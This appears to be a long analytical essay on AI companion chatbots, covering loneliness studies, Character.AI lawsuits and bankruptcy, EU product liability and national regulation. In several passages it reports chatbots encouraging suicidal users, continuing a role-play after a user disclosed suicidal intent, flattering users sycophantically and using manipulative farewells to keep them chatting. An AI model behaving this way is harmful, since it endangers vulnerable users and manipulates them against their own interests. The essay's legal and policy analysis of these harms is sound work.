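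Surveys find more loneliness among people who use AI as a companion. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper article. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that this group was lonelier than the rest. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether lonely young people turn to AI, whether AI changes their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with people. Alegre describes the same mechanism, but the link doesn't by itself establish which came first.

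The Gallup survey also suggests how short-term relief can coexist with long-term loneliness. Young people who scrolled through online content when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet those with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. An AI companion might likewise ease loneliness for an evening without making it less frequent.

Alegre expects people who get used to an always-available partner to find real ones disappointing. According to the title of a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel "more effortful and less satisfying over time".

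### Which products a ban would cover

The wording of Alegre's proposed ban depends on what a product is designed to do, but companies can describe their products in many ways, and Chai calls itself a "social AI platform". If Alegre is right that nobody sold Pierre's chatbot as a relationship, a ban based on marketing would have missed the case that prompted her to write. A court could look at the design instead, and then Rialan's remark about optimising the model to be more emotional and engaging would count against Chai.

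Other definitions depend on how people use the software. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Olunrewaju, in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, includes any chatbot that people can use for companionship or emotional support. A sales ban that used either definition would cover ChatGPT.

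A narrow definition, however, would miss most of the behaviour Alegre worries about. In a survey of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' main trial, a third said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product made for companionship. Legislators would have to choose between banning a small part of AI companionship and banning some of the most widely used software in the world.

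The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar objection in November 2025 to American bills that would keep AI companions from children. In *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect*, ITIF warns that one bill's language would cover ChatGPT, Claude and even Siri. It also argues that bans would deprive young people of tutoring, round-the-clock support and a place to practise social skills, and would force companies to check every user's age. ITIF would rather improve parental controls.

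Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Alegre's proposal, because a tutor is not a replacement for an emotional relationship. ITIF's figure of 72% of young people having tried a companion is evidence that the products are popular, not that they help. The objection to age checks is stronger, but it applies only to the milder of Alegre's two options, a ban for under-18s, since a ban for everyone needs no age checks. The milder ban may require adults to identify themselves to companies that hold their most private conversations, which is a serious drawback for anyone who cares as much as Alegre does about the privacy of thought.

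Either ban would be hard to enforce. The law firm CMS reports that when Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, smaller developers set up services for the displaced teenagers and advertised on social media.

### Weighing harm against benefit

In the essay, Alegre describes the harm companion AIs can cause as "far outweighing any purported benefit to our societies". She doesn't discuss the most striking evidence of benefit, which had appeared eleven months earlier. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% of them, about 30 people, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students had chosen the app themselves, the survey had no comparison group, and the technology is now several generations old. But Claire's belief that Pierre would have lived without Eliza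 is evidence of much the same kind, and it would be inconsistent to take her seriously and ignore the students, because in both cases someone close to the events is judging what would have happened otherwise.

Knox and colleagues measure a companion's harm against two alternatives, a world without it and a world in which its makers designed it more responsibly. Chatbots' encouragement of suicidal users and manipulative replies to goodbyes are strong evidence that companies could have designed their products better. Justifying a ban on all companions would require evidence that people would be better off without even well-designed ones. The month-long trials come closest to testing this because they used chatbots that weren't sold by subscription. The trials found little harm and little lasting benefit.

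Alegre is therefore right to be sceptical of the industry's promise to cure loneliness, but the evidence does not show harms "far outweighing" benefits. Nobody knows how many suicides companions have contributed to or how many they have prevented, and comparing the two would require at least a rough estimate of each. Her option of banning sales to children is easier to justify, since legislators often keep products from children on weaker evidence than they would need to ban them for adults.

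## Who is liable: courts and laws from 2024 to December 2026

A ban would not help people whom companion apps have already harmed. They need someone to hold responsible, and Alegre thinks it should be the company. She suspects that talk of robot rights helps companies avoid responsibility. On Pondering AI she said that she wasn't worried about the robots, but that treating a machine as autonomous lets its makers say "it's not our problem anymore".

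She has some grounds for this. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed it. In a Canadian small claims case, Air Canada denied responsibility for what its website chatbot had told a customer about fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay.

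Alegre is right that a human in the chatbot's place might face charges. In 2017 a Massachusetts court convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend, by text and phone, to go through with his suicide. Some platforms warn users that a character is not a real therapist, or that the platform accepts no legal liability, but Alegre told The Breaker that vulnerable users may not take such notices seriously.

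Alegre sees access to justice as the main gap in the law because few families can afford to sue. She thinks individual lawsuits warn of the problem and get legislators' attention, but will never be enough on their own. The American cases so far support her view.

### The cases against Character.AI

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, filed a lawsuit in a federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024 against the maker of Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the founders had just returned to Google in a deal worth $2.7 billion to Character.AI. Garcia's claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, a maker's or seller's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product.

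The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was not a product and that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims. The company relied partly on its users' right to receive speech, which protects it just as well as rights for the chatbot itself would, and it claimed no such rights for the chatbot.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed Alphabet and a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the rest of the case proceed, including the claims against Google, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which draws on the court record. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia complained of defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not insofar as Garcia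 complained of "ideas or expressions" within it.

The line between a defect in the app and expression would be hard to draw in a case like Pierre's. The missing response to a user who mentions suicide looks like a defect, while Eliza's promise of a life together in paradise looks like expression. Training a character to agree with everything a user writes could count as either.

On free speech, Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* rightly stresses that last phrase. Some readers took the ruling as final, including the law firm Akin Gump in the title of *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway objected that the defendants had compared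 chatbots with other media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Courthouse News quotes her. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. The critics may yet win this point, since users plainly receive ideas from chatbots, but a court could still examine the age checks and the missing safeguards.

The parties in Garcia's case announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, and Garcia permanently withdrew the suit on 15 October, so no higher court will rule on these questions in her case. The settlement terms are not on the court's docket.

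The Texas complaint of December 2024, which appeared the same week as Alegre's essay, ended the same way. Two parents sued on behalf of their children. On Pondering AI, Alegre described one of their allegations, that a chatbot had suggested to a boy that he might murder his parents for limiting his screen time. The court dismissed the case on 21 October 2026 at the request of both sides, without ruling on whether any of the allegations were true. Suits from Colorado and New York also settled that month.

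By then Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy, on 12 October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits may therefore have hurt the company more than they changed the law, although it also had trouble making money. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell its assets free of all claims, which generally means that people with earlier claims against the company can't pursue the buyer.

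The assets for sale include users' chats. In her 2025 testimony to the US Senate, Garcia objected to a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale and counted 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder offered more than $32 million and will not receive the accounts of under-18s. Alegre had asked what happens to intimate conversations when a company withdraws a chatbot. In this case, adults' chat histories will pass to the new owner if the court approves the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

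### Suits against general-purpose chatbots

The newer lawsuits mostly concern chatbots that companies sell as tools. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over their son's suicide, which followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In November, a North Carolina couple's product liability suit against Google reached a federal court. They allege that the Gemini chatbot on a school laptop drew their 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

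States are suing too. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and at least six other states followed on 14 October. Kentucky has sued Character.AI. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports on the 2025 conversations the state cites, but notes that the app did not behave this way when he tried it. These suits avoid two of the difficulties a family faces, because the state pays for the case and, under consumer protection law, can challenge a company's practices without proving what caused a particular death.

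Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The closest thing to a precedent is a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor. Brookings interprets the verdict as a sign that courts will treat harmful design as a product defect. That reasoning could help families suing over AI companions, but the verdict does not bind other courts.

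### The European rules

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it does not list loneliness. The ban might cover a companion that talked a suicidal user out of seeking help. It is much less likely to cover the pleading farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, because keeping someone in a chat for another minute is hardly significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but victims receive none of that money.

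Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello point out in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that, for companions not covered by the ban, the Act requires little more than telling users that they are dealing with AI. Data protection law has had more effect so far. Italy's regulator, acting without a lawsuit, ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023 and fined it 5 million euros in 2025.

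In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden on claimants who had to prove a company was at fault, for example by letting courts presume that the fault had led to the AI's harmful output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The new Product Liability Directive did become law. It replaces rules from 1985 and doesn't require claimants to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. It counts software as a product, including software that runs on a company's servers, and forbids companies to exclude their liability by contract. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law.

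### Pierre's case under the new directive

Pierre died in early 2023, so the old rules would govern a claim by his widow, Claire. The claim would probably fail, because Belgium's 1991 law defines a product as a tangible object, which an app is not, and its three-year limit for suing has almost certainly passed. The new rules would apply if a company released an app like Chai in January 2027 and the same events followed.

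Under the directive, Claire could sue the app's manufacturer, wherever it is based. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she could also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, but a downloaded app may have neither. Apple or Google would be liable for an app in their stores only in narrow circumstances, for example if the store made the app look like its own. Claire might therefore win in Belgium and then have to ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. She could not sue EleutherAI, because the directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A company that built a commercial app on that software would be liable for it.

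The company would reply that Eliza's messages were information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed bad health advice, and the new directive's preamble also excludes information. Claire's lawyers would have a stronger case if they challenged how the software behaved rather than the content of any one message. Conway drew a similar distinction in Florida.

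A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how they will foreseeably use it. Users of an app that offers lonely people a confidant will foreseeably mention suicide, so the missing safeguard is a strong basis for a claim. Chai added one within weeks of learning of the death, which suggests that it wasn't difficult. Under the directive, a later improvement doesn't by itself prove the earlier version defective, but Claire could also point to the social networks that already had such a feature. She would find it harder to argue that the chatbot's weeks of agreement were a defect, since the product is meant to provide agreeable conversation.

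Damage would be the easiest part of a claim to prove. The directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm, and national law decides whether relatives can recover for grief. It does not cover a loss of privacy on its own or manipulation that causes no injury, so someone whose only complaint was a breach of freedom of thought would receive no compensation.

Causation would probably decide the case. If Claire shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, such as internal tests and records of how it trained the model. If she then proves a defect, the court must presume that it caused the death if the death is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect. A suicide after an app failed to respond to suicidal messages arguably fits. The company can rebut the presumption, and would use Pierre's medical history to do so: the crisis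 a year earlier, his turn to religion and whatever his psychiatrist knew. Questions that VRT's journalists could not get answered would come up in court.

The company could also argue that a helpline number would not have saved a man who had already decided to join Eliza. Claire's best claim would probably focus on the last conversation, in which the chatbot continued the role-play after he told it he was suicidal.

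The old rules still apply to an app that was already on sale before the cut-off, but EU law can treat a substantially modified product as a new one. A company that gave its old app a new language model in 2027 might therefore bring it under the new directive. No court has yet decided how large such a change must be.

### Blame for replies nobody wrote

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can be to blame for a sentence that none of its staff wrote or expected. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it would be unjust to blame the makers of learning machines for behaviour they could not predict, which may leave nobody to blame.

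Voinea, Register and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about chatbots in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), which begins with Pierre's death. They compare chatbots with novels and video games. Goethe chose every word of *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, but he could do nothing about the young men who reportedly killed themselves after it was published. A chatbot company has less control over the words, because the user helps to make up the story, but it can monitor conversations, notice recurring kinds of harm and change the software. Voinea and colleagues hold people responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and prevented. A company can be sure that some users will mention suicide, even though it can't predict which ones. Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT alone has more than a million such conversations a week.

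This is a good answer to Matthias, but it creates a privacy problem that should concern Alegre in particular. A company that watches its users more closely can prevent more harm, but it also leaves their thoughts less private. Software that reacts to a suicidal message without storing it or showing it to staff would avoid some of this conflict, but detecting a gradual slide into dependence requires a record of weeks of conversation.

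Voinea and colleagues also quote a journalist's summary of the sceptical view, that blaming AI companies is "a moral panic based on shaky evidence". The evidence about what caused particular deaths is shaky. But Chai was at fault for offering strangers a chatbot to confide in without preparing it to respond to suicidal messages, whether or not that killed Pierre, just as a driver who speeds past a school is at fault even if no child steps out.

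### What governments did instead of a ban

California, Britain and Australia have all stopped short of Alegre's full ban. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Alegre calls such guardrails a false flag, but the law would have required the crisis response that Eliza lacked. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation and recover their legal fees, which makes it easier for a family without money to find a lawyer. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companions from children.

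Britain has come closer to the milder of Alegre's two options. In June 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the UK would be the first country to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play. Other chatbots would have to check a user's age before enabling sexually explicit features. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) reports the objection that this would miss general companion apps, where users can create intimate characters. It also describes existing standards for chatbots in schools, under which developers should avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand". Extending that rule to all chatbots would address what Alegre means by coercive control more directly than a rule about sexual content does.

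In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, ordered Chai's maker and three other companion companies to explain how they protect children from sexual conversations and material about self-harm. Such an order legally requires a company to provide information but does not mean it broke the law. Since March 2026, an enforceable industry code has also required companion chatbots to check users' ages before exposing them to such material. Pierre was in his thirties, so neither the British plan nor Australia's age checks would have kept him from Eliza.

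### Recalls and a duty of care

Gaia Bernstein, the law professor who wrote the Brookings paper, thinks that proposals to keep companions from children should be called recalls, not bans, because the product leaves the market until its maker shows that it is safe. New companions would need approval before launch, as medicines do. She argues that an agency with the power to order a recall would rarely have to use it, because carmakers and medical device companies usually act first to avoid the order. A company could fix a chatbot with a remote update, and app stores could remove products from foreign companies that refused.

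Bernstein's scheme would require companies to show that their products do not disrupt children's social development, instead of requiring a regulator to prove harm. The month-long trials found so little harm that a regulator who had to prove it would probably leave most companions on sale. Under her scheme, a company could need years to show that a companion is safe, and might never get it approved. Until it did, the recall would work much like a ban.

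Fraser and colleagues want a more adaptable approach. They sort existing rules into three groups: "locks and blocks", such as age checks and filters; measures against unhealthy relationships with chatbots; and procedures that hold companies accountable. They find that Australia is strong on age checks and accountability but weaker on relationships, while OpenAI's own policies are stronger on relationships and weaker on the other two. They recommend combining all three and adding a general duty of care towards users.

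They reason, much as Alegre does, that a company that controls someone's closest relationship has power over that person. But they also find that companions often complement human relationships and that most users know what they are talking to, so they would limit the company's power without taking the product away. A general duty would protect adults as well as children, and could cover a chatbot that harmfully agrees with a user for six weeks, even if no single message broke a rule. It would also leave companies unsure what the law requires until regulators or courts had decided some cases, and so far the companies have settled before a court could rule.
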